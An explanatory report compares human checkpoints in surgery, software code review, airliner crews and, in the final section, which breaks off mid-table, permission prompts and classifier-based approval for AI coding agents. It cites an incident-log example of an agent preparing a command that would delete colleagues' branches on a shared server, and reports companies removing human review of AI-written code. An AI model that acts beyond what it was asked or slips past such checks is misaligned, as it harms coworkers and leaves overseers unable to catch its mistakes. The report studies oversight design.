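A time-out in which everybody misses the wrong name still looks complete in the record. The low figures for trainees and students may also mean that they noticed errors but did not want to correct a senior surgeon. Tartaglia and Matos suggest that the hierarchy in operating rooms may lead people to leave out relevant information. If so, introducing everyone by name is one of the more useful items on the list, because it gives junior staff a chance to speak before they have to raise a problem.

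These teams' time-outs caught half the errors, which is worthwhile for a pause of under a minute. They were therefore still working as checkpoints, though much weaker ones than hospitals' nearly perfect compliance figures would suggest.

The checklist may also prevent errors before the team pauses to check for them. An anaesthetist who knows that someone will ask about antibiotics has a reason to give them on time, just as loan officers at Berg's bank may have stopped submitting applications they could not defend. This effect depends on people expecting a real question, and it would probably fade if staff learned that the nurse ticks the box regardless.

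### Recording and prompting in the operating theatre

Møller et al. and Rennie et al. both used the Operating Room Black Box, which records video, sound and data such as the patient's vital signs throughout an operation. Reviewers can watch what the team did as often as they need to, instead of relying on the team's own account. Staff may also get used to a camera more easily than to an observer with a clipboard.

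Few hospitals routinely use such a system. *The OR black box in urology* reports that systematic monitoring during operations is rare in ordinary practice. A French survey, *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, reports that several countries have adopted continuous recording, but it also describes a culture of secrecy about what goes wrong during surgery. The need for consent also limits recording. In Copenhagen, staff turned the recorder off if they did not have consent.

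A recording that someone reviews a week later can improve the next checklist, but it cannot stop the operation it shows. The system would have to detect a missed item and alert the team before the first cut. Turley and Brindle report that Rennie and colleagues propose continuous video to give teams feedback in real time. An alert could make it harder to tick a box for something that nobody said, but it could not detect whether the people who said it were paying attention.

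Putting the checklist on a screen has not ensured that teams follow it. In the Belgian study, teams completed fewer of the items when they used an electronic version (142 procedures) than when they used paper (70). Communication and engagement were no worse with the electronic version, which eased the fear that staff would talk to the computer instead of to each other. In Copenhagen, the list appeared only on the computer screen. One nurse ticked the items while the surgeon usually led the time-out, and the software accepted a tick whether or not anyone had spoken.

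## Mandatory code review

In many software companies, a programmer cannot add a change to the shared code until a colleague has approved it. Approving takes one click and is as easy as ticking the surgical checklist, but a proper review takes much longer than the checklist's three minutes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company and found that the typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

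A company that dropped the rule could therefore recover roughly a fifth of its developers' working time. AI tools have made the rule a greater burden, because they write code much faster than people can read it.

### How a pull request works

Suppose a developer at an online shop needs to change how the site calculates delivery charges. She edits her own copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the shared version. It shows every line she added or removed. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the lines and asks why the code still charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50 when the shop promises free delivery from £50. She corrects the mistake, the colleague approves the change, and she merges it into the shared code.

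A company can set a merge rule that blocks a code change until someone other than its author approves it. On GitHub, a website where many companies keep their code, authors cannot approve their own pull requests. The software enforces the rule, as the distance between the key switches enforces the two-person rule in a Minuteman control centre. But a reviewer can still approve a change without reading it, and an administrator can switch the rule off.

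The approval also covers only the finished change, not each command that an AI agent ran while writing it.

### From inspection meetings to a single reviewer

Code review began as a much heavier procedure. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development*. A moderator held a meeting to go through the work with a small team, which typically included the program's designer, its coder and a tester. The team recorded the errors it found, and the moderator made sure somebody fixed them. Inspections were meant to catch errors early, when they took less work to correct.

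Most companies now use a lighter form of review, without a meeting. *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that a typical change at Google altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed review in under four hours. Google had introduced review mainly to make engineers write code that others could understand. By 2018, its engineers also valued review for teaching colleagues, maintaining common standards and preventing accidents.

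Review by a second person probably survived because it came to require much less effort. Its purpose also broadened, which makes its effect harder to measure. A reviewer who finds no bugs may still learn how the delivery charges work, which helps if the site breaks while the author is on holiday.

Some evidence suggests that review also reduces bugs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2014 study of open-source projects in which participation in review predicted fewer defects after release. But projects that review carefully may be careful in other ways too.

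### Who requires the second person?

In most companies, mandatory code review is an internal rule, backed by a professional norm that good teams review each other's code. The company can relax the rule as easily as it made it.

Financial audits give some companies another reason to keep mandatory code review. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to assess the controls behind their financial reports. Auditors therefore look at how changes reach billing and accounting software. An approved pull request is convenient evidence of separation of duties, meaning that no developer could alter the figures alone. But the act does not mention code review, and a company might satisfy its auditors in another way, such as having each change released by someone other than the developer who wrote it.

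Businesses that handle card payments also have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies impose by contract. Version 4 requires a business to review its custom software for security weaknesses before release, using "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". It requires the reviewers to be "individuals other than the originating code author", and management to approve the result, only if the business reviews code manually.

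The standard therefore requires a review but not a human reviewer. A company could replace its human reviewers with an automated tool and still comply, and it would then avoid duties that apply only to human review.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company, which sells customer-support software to businesses, gave its engineers AI coding tools without spending limits.

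*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and estimated the gain at about 1.5 times. They are more confident of its direction than its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

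The target counted merged pull requests, not reviews, and reviewing changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about 2.1 times as many pull requests per reviewer.

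It helps to turn the percentages into numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310. Human reviewers had commented on about 39 of the 100, and they commented on about 65 of the 310. Silent approvals rose from about 50 to 155. The number with no human review at all rose from about 11 to 99, a ninefold increase. (The published shares are rounded, so the later numbers add up to slightly more than 310.)

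People thus commented on more pull requests than before. There were also more reviewers, so each did about as much careful reviewing as earlier. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer still completed about three reviews with comments a month. The extra work was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person, and approvals without comment roughly doubled for each reviewer. Reviewers seem more likely to have run out of time than to have lost interest.

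Some of the bypassing was deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of requiring human sign-off. But even at the start, 11% of pull requests had no human review.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. The AI-written ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The decline in review came from total volume rather than from leniency toward AI-written code, and it also affected code that people wrote themselves.

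Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure rose to 114 hours at the worst point and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the company recovered, but only because fewer changes went through careful review.

### Did quality suffer?

Pull requests that reverse an earlier change became a slightly smaller share of the total. This suggests the company was not letting through many more serious bugs, since developers would have had to undo more changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there.

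He and his colleagues call the share of pull requests that developers eventually merged essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Either way, the share is a weak measure of quality, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code.

The reversal rate may have stayed steady because human reviewers never caught many serious bugs, or because the AI reviewers now catch them instead. The damage may also take longer to appear than a reversal does. Code that works today can still be so tangled that the next developer breaks it, and fewer people now know how it works. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

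He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they accept that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The review figures also come from one company, with no comparison group. The company was unusually keen on AI and had many new projects, so they treat its productivity gain as an upper bound, not a typical result. The overall figures come from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

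People therefore still reviewed about two thirds of the company's changes, mostly without commenting. It is unknown whether these reviews still caught errors, because nobody planted errors to test them, as researchers did with surgical time-outs.

### Reviewers short of time

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers what had changed. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and in July and August 2026 surveyed 2,590 others at the same company. They do not name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

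Among respondents who could compare the present with the time before AI-written code, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said it had become easier. Large pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Almost half (47%) said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

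Part of the problem is that some authors no longer understand what they submit. Among respondents, 49% said authors had become worse at explaining their changes, while 26% said they had become better. One interviewee asked an author about a choice in the code and learned that the AI had made it and the author had left it in.

Reviewers used to read a colleague's code quickly if they knew that colleague wrote reliable code, which saved time for riskier work. But a colleague's record is a poor guide when the reviewer can't tell how much of a change that colleague wrote or read, and one interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's.

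Pull requests without a useful description had become less common, perhaps because AI tools write descriptions readily. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted toward larger questions, such as whether a change was well designed and solved the right problem. If AI tools fix typos and add missing tests, reviewers may spend more of their attention on these more important questions.

AI reviewers had not solved the shortage of time, however. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and most users thought it made their reviews faster and better. But users found it no easier to keep up than non-users did, and if anything slightly harder, perhaps because overloaded developers are more likely to turn to AI. Newman and colleagues also found that 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

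The respondents' favourite remedy was for authors to review their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else to look. This would save the second reviewer time while still requiring their review. Self-review cannot replace that independent check, because an author who misunderstood the task is likely to overlook the same mistake again.

These are opinions from a single company. Only 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and frustrated reviewers may have been more willing to respond. The interviews and the survey also disagree in places. Interviewees complained that authors increasingly ignored their comments, but survey respondents said this had become less common. The interviewees had heavier loads and may have experienced the problem at its worst.

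### Is human review declining everywhere?

Researchers can compare many open-source projects because their code and reviews are public. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects by 224 organisations involved in AI. These projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter studied. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the three quarters to June 2026.

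The share of pull requests with a human review held at about 80% among those with no detectable use of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower among those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active developers may account for it.

The clear exception was 42 "fleet" accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter with the help of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by 2026. Among projects active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40%, so some of the fall came from a change in which projects the accounts worked on. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may not have used AI.

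Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for those that showed no sign of it. Some of the latter may have used AI without leaving a trace. Regular contributors were submitting more code by then, with a median increase of 183%, so the total number of comments may not have fallen, but each line was getting less attention in both groups.

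*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that open-source projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written pull requests. Developers may have trusted the agents at first and then learned to check their work.

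Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends can reverse depending on how reviews are counted. The main difficulty is how to classify the developer who told the agent what to write. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, this developer was the only person who examined the change, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

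The stricter count is the right one for a human checkpoint. Someone who asks an agent for a change, watches it make the change and then approves it has prepared that change, much as a manager who dictates a letter has written it. That person may spot some mistakes, but will probably miss any that came from a misunderstanding in their own instructions.

Human review fell sharply at the company where managers set a target for output, but it largely held for ordinary contributors to open-source projects, where no manager sets one. This rough comparison fits the idea that competitive pressure, not AI alone, weakens review.

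### Should a person have to look?

Some companies have gone further and deliberately removed human review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also list OpenAI among the companies that have built software with little or no human involvement. They cite Martin Monperrus's 2026 paper *The End of Code Review*, which claims that coding agents supersede human inspection.

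Bodkin and colleagues see Anthropic moving the same way. They cite Boris Cherny, the creator of its coding agent, Claude Code, who placed the company at a stage where software reviews changes automatically and people step in only for exceptions.

There is a reasonable case for this. A tired reviewer who approves 20 changes in an afternoon will catch little, and the approval may make everyone else less careful. Automated tests apply the same checks to every change. If the real choice is between silent approval and thorough testing, the tests may well be safer. The steady reversal rate at the company He and colleagues studied is at least consistent with this argument.

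Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering leaders are discussing whether to verify code by testing it instead of reviewing it. He asks how much testing would be enough, and how anyone would know that new tests check the right things. If one AI system misreads a request and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests will pass even though the code does the wrong thing.

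Newman and colleagues describe an AI tool that fixed a fault in an email product but broke the way people view their mail 99% of the time. An interviewee called the change "insidious" because it looked correct. The tests and the human review both missed the new fault, and the team noticed it only after merging the change.

The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed as well. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. Of the abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, 60% had mostly unhelpful comments, judging by whether the comments contained words linked to serious problems. The paper also cites an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments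 but on fewer than 20% of comments from any AI tool.

They conclude that AI should assist human reviewers, not replace them. But the difference in merge rates doesn't show that AI reviews were worse. If no person reviewed a pull request, perhaps nobody on the project wanted it. A high merge rate also doesn't show that a reviewer is good, because a reviewer's job includes stopping bad changes.

By contrast, Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of all pull requests. The stated reasons are security and the need for a human to be responsible. The Debian source is a page for a vote on the use of language models, which is weaker evidence of a rule in force than a published guideline.

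Another argument for mandatory review is that it makes someone responsible for a change, which better tests would not do even if they caught more bugs. If a change exposes customers' data, somebody should be able to explain why the company made it and answer for the decision. When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the company has someone to blame, but that person may know nothing about the change. The reviewer is then in a similar position to the pharmacist whose licence is at risk while someone else decides how many prescriptions to fill in an hour.

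Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing whether people understand the code instead of whether they clicked to approve it. Independent auditors would pick random pieces of work at an AI company and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to produce their answers. If nobody understood an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and if only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No company has tried the scheme, and because it samples work, it would miss most individual mistakes.

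A less drastic option is to save human attention for the changes that matter most. Gergely describes a tool at Uber that estimates how risky each change is and encourages developers to take more care over the risky ones. But a company under pressure could classify more and more of its changes as low-risk, just as a bank could raise its threshold for requiring a second approval.

Many developers may already be letting AI decide whether to approve changes. Gergely hears that some approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments. A person still signs off, as the merge rule requires, but adds nothing to the AI's review. His evidence is anecdotal, though it fits the rise in silent approvals that He and colleagues measured.

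### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon appeared to be strengthening human review because of AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change.

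Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial claims.

Leaked documents cast doubt on the denial but don't disprove it. Roytburg cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that a senior vice president had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. That could mean an extra approval, but it could also mean more tests or a slower release.

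However, Amazon had announced a human check after an earlier incident. In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending failed in one of the company's 39 regions. The *Financial Times* linked the failure to AI, while Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls. The company said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access", where "production" means the live systems that customers use.

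The two statements are compatible. The peer review rule governs who may access live systems, whether or not AI is involved, and it followed a failure in the cloud business. The rule that Amazon denied would have covered AI-assisted code and followed failures on the retail site. The March reports are therefore poor evidence that Amazon restored a human check on AI-written code. The evidence for the earlier rule is stronger because Amazon announced it itself. The company cited learning from its own operations as the reason and didn't mention any regulator.

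## Flight engineers and second pilots in airliners

Aviation law sets the minimum crew for an airliner, so an airline cannot drop a crew member as easily as a software company can relax its merge rule. Large American airliners once had to carry a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and other systems, but today's designs need only two pilots. The requirement for a second pilot has so far survived. In 2015 European regulators also advised airlines never to leave one person alone in the cockpit. They softened the advice a year later and restored it in 2026.

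### How two pilots check each other

One pilot flies the aircraft and the other monitors. Suppose air traffic control clears them to climb to 33,000 feet and the flying pilot enters 35,000 into the autopilot. The monitoring pilot heard the same instruction and should point out the mistake before the aircraft climbs too far.

The monitoring pilot also watches the other pilot. ALPA, the main American pilots' union, says that pilots sitting side by side can pick up nods and gestures, and that the monitoring pilot can notice when the other's thinking declines and take control. *Report of The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes a "two-communication" rule, under which one pilot takes over if the other fails to respond properly to two spoken prompts.

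The monitoring pilot's check is looser than a bank's, because most of the flying pilot's actions take effect immediately and the monitoring pilot can only correct them afterwards. The two pilots also hear the same radio and read similar instruments, so they can share a misunderstanding, as the three people at Citibank did.

### The rise and removal of the flight engineer

Airlines first carried flight engineers to make repairs in flight or at remote stations, as Pan American did on its flying boats in the 1930s. After a series of accidents in the 1940s, pilots and engineers argued that four-engine aircraft in busier skies needed a third person in the cockpit. The airlines replied that flights within the United States no longer required any of the engineer's old duties. Regulators sided with the crews, and from 1948 any transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds had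 to carry a flight engineer.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule for newer designs. A manufacturer now had to show that its proposed crew was sufficient for safe operation, given each person's workload. The FAA certified the DC-9 for two people that year and the Boeing 737 two years later. The DC-9's manufacturer had put every flight control within the pilots' reach and simplified other systems.

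From then on, a third person flew in some 737s because of union contracts and arbitration, which lie outside the four forces of liability, regulation, insurance and professional norms. Arbitrators decided on a three-person crew for United Air Lines in 1970, and three other airlines followed. Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike the next year to keep it, and in 1979 a presidential board settled the dispute by getting both sides to accept a two-person crew. Only United and Western still had three-person crews after that.

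The task force's chronology says the 737 was certified for two people from the beginning. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says instead that Boeing required three in the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. The chronology is the better source because it dates each decision.

The last big dispute concerned the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 that the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, the government averted a walkout on 2 March 1981 by agreeing to a presidential task force. Its three members reported in July that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third was not justified on safety grounds. They expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, then in development. The chairman, John McLucas, had run the FAA, whose decision the task force was reviewing, and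 the other two members came from NASA and the Air Force.

### The evidence in 1981

McLucas and colleagues examined 230 accidents on American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They classed 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
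| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

McLucas and colleagues found that only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. For crew-related accidents, the smaller crew had a lower rate per departure but a higher rate per hour. They preferred to compare accidents per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

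The rates imply that two-person crews had only about 23 crew-related accidents in the decade. With so few, chance alone could move their rate by about 40% in either direction, so a modest benefit from the third person could easily have gone undetected. McLucas and colleagues accept that the accidents favour neither crew size, but failing to find a difference does not establish their conclusion that crews of two are "at least as safe" as crews of three.

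Some other evidence favoured the third person. In a voluntary reporting scheme, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first. The task force gave these figures little weight because nobody had verified the reports and crews chose whether to file them.

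It also cited a study of approach and landing accidents in which the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of twelve cases. But this is the selection problem again, because a study of accidents leaves out any flights that a warning had saved.

To certify the DC-9-80, its manufacturer, Douglas, timed pilots' tasks, but it conceded that this method did not capture mental workload. Company and FAA pilots also flew a simulated airline schedule, each crew for three days in a row, and the evaluation team agreed unanimously that a crew of two was enough. ALPA pointed out that the pilots' logs recorded many errors even though the workload had never been high.

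The union wanted the FAA to test each new aircraft in a simulator with crews of two and three. The FAA replied that the law only let it accept or reject the crew that a manufacturer proposed. McLucas and colleagues thought that no practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size, because training, cockpit design and personality matter too. They may have been right, but without such a test the manufacturer never had to show that two people were as safe as three.

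### The rule that protects the second pilot

The second pilot has the kind of fixed legal protection that the flight engineer lost in 1965. The American rule that McLucas and colleagues cite requires at least two pilots on any large airliner, however easy the aircraft is to fly. The European rule, as summarised in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), requires two on any commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. A manufacturer that designs a cockpit for one person therefore has to get the rule changed before an airline can fly the aircraft with one pilot.

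Manufacturers have asked European regulators about two ways of flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would handle the whole flight.

The first idea is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry extra ones so that the crew can take turns resting. Flying with two pilots instead of three would save an airline a third of its pilot hours on that route. But Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit. They assume that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, in which case two pilots could not replace three on a longer flight. Airlines would still have to pay for new automation and training. The forecast depends on that assumption, and manufacturers' main financial reason to pursue the idea is that the limits might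 change.

### What the European research found

Rutten and colleagues wrote for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had asked whether flying with one pilot awake in cruise could be as safe as flying with two. They drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots, earlier studies and two simulator experiments, and concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

Losing the cross-check was one of the main reasons. In one simulated flight, a passenger fell ill while the flying pilot was alone, and the pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The pilots noticed the error only when the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Rutten and colleagues think software could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's check in general.

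A lone pilot may also fall ill. In a 1971 study in which pilots feigned subtle incapacitation, their colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice. No single instrument can yet detect every kind of incapacitation. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late or miss a subtle change, and cargo flights may have no attendants.

Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem at once, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness, and it is unclear whether someone who was asleep could do it in time. The pilot left at the controls may be drowsy too. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

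Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the solo period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes and healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between visits.

More encouragingly, the lone pilot's workload in that experiment stayed comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part.

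Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so the conclusion partly reflects missing information. It shows that nobody has proved the idea safe enough, which doesn't mean the idea is dangerous.

Even under the present rule, European guidance lets one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, plus 20 minutes to wake up fully, while the other flies. The proposal would leave one pilot on watch alone for 120 to 150 minutes while the other rested outside the cockpit.

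### Unions, manufacturers and regulators since 2025

EASA's research reached a similar conclusion about using one pilot for the whole flight. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency will need more research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend going ahead. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, EASA has no timetable for changing the rules and does not foresee single-pilot airliners in the next decade.

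Pilots' unions welcomed the findings. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the United Nations aviation body that automation can help two pilots but cannot make up for the absence of one. It doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) believes the idea has stalled "for the time being", FLYER reports, but warns that the motives behind it remain.

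Airbus accepted the conclusions. It said that for the foreseeable future safety meant having "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" and that pilots would remain central to operations. One pilot in command would satisfy that statement, so it does not commit Airbus to keeping two pilots awake in the cockpit.

*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), an article on the German site aero.de, reports that in September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The agency acted after fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemptions' operating conditions. Business jets differ from airliners in many ways, but the case shows that a regulator can require a second pilot again after allowing operators to fly with one, and that operators may not follow the conditions of such an exemption.

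### The Germanwings advice

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, EASA published a temporary recommendation that at least two crew members, including one qualified pilot, be in the cockpit at all times. If a pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would normally come in. The recommendation also allowed "other equivalent mitigating measures".

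A flight attendant who serves as the second person under this advice is more a witness than a checker. The attendant cannot judge most of what a pilot does, but can open the door for the returning pilot and call for help. The measure takes a few minutes of an attendant's time, so airlines had little to gain from dropping it.

The objections were about safety instead. In *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), the pilots' association ECA complained that regulators had responded to an extremely rare event without thoroughly assessing threats and risks. EASA asked those affected how well the advice was working and collected their answers in *Summary of survey results SIB 2015-04* (2016). In July 2016, after talks with industry, the agency left the decision to each airline. A spokesman quoted by RTÉ said the decision depended on how well an airline knew its crews and managed its own risks.

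EASA reversed its position in May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight, with the emphasis now on illness rather than deliberate crashes. It cites cases in which the only pilot in the cockpit became incapacitated and the aircraft flew on unmonitored. The reinforced door, meant to stop attackers, can also prevent the other pilot from getting back in.

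The agency now had ten more years of experience. The United States, China and Japan require two people, and some European airlines had kept the practice voluntarily. EASA concluded that the practice had not created risks that outweighed the danger of a pilot being locked out. It also tried to limit the side effects a second person might cause. The attendant must not sit in a pilot's seat and needs training in how to respond if the pilot is obviously incapacitated, and airlines should keep the door open as briefly as possible. A third pilot or a flight engineer may do the job instead, if there is one on board.

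The recommendation is still not mandatory, but an airline that wants to leave a pilot alone in the cockpit is now expected to show its national authority, with a documented risk assessment, that doing so is equally safe. Having one pilot fly the cruise alone would conflict with the recommendation unless somebody else sat in the cockpit or the airline could show this.

### Who has to prove what

Serious accidents are too rare for the record to show how many people a cockpit needs, and in these disputes the side that had to prove its case usually lost. In 1981 the manufacturer had to show only that two people could cope. The union therefore had to show that a third made flying safer, and its evidence was suggestive but weak. In 2025 the researchers asked whether one pilot awake was as safe as two, which required evidence that the advocates of a smaller crew did not have.

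The Germanwings advice fits the same pattern, though less closely because it was never binding. In 2016 an airline could drop the second person after assessing the risks itself. Since 2026 airlines have been expected to convince an authority that the alternative is equally safe.

Automation has also replaced more of the flight engineer's job than of the second pilot's. By 1981 improved systems had taken over or simplified much of the engineer's work with engines and fuel, but not the engineer's informal work as an extra lookout. The FAA chose a collision-warning system for airliners only in June 1981, a week before the task force reported, and expected production to take another three or four years. The engineer's checking ended because the job it came with had ended. In cruise, much of the second pilot's job is to check and be ready to take over, and no machine yet does both.

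Removing the second pilot would also leave nobody in the cockpit to take over from the first, whereas after the third crew member was removed, either remaining pilot could land the aircraft alone. Regulators might have demanded stronger proof for that reason alone, so three cases from one industry cannot show how much the burden of proof itself mattered.

Manufacturers can also infer from a demand for equal safety what they would have to build. According to Rutten and colleagues, this includes a system that detects an incapacitated pilot about as quickly as another pilot would, and a cross-check at least as good as a second pilot's. A manufacturer that could demonstrate both would answer two of the strongest objections to leaving one pilot alone in cruise.

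## Human approval of AI agents' actions

In 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to approve actions one at a time. It tested whether an automated check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through the requests, an easier comparison than the one the aviation researchers chose. In Anthropic's main experiment, users caught very little.

### One permission prompt

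A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for its user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent lists the branches, picks those whose names match a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. If prompts are on, it stops and shows the programmer the command, which she can allow or refuse.

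She should refuse this command because it would delete branches on the shared server, where colleagues may still need them, and she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The mistake is easy to miss because the agent is doing roughly what she asked, and only a few words of the command show which copies it will delete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) adapts this example from the company's internal incident log.

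The approval prompt lets the user check the command, which the agent chose. It is a weaker check on the instruction, because the user wrote that herself. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the finished code. The prompt also covers such effects, including the deletion of a colleague's branch.

### From always asking to never asking

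Users can usually choose how often an agent stops to ask. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, four of which cover the usual range:

| Setting | What the agent does without asking | Who checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time (Manual) | Reads project files and takes a few other low-risk actions | The user |
| Ask for some actions | Also edits files and runs common file commands | The user |
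| Let a classifier decide (auto mode) | Whatever the classifier allows | A second AI model |
| Never ask | Nearly everything | Nobody |

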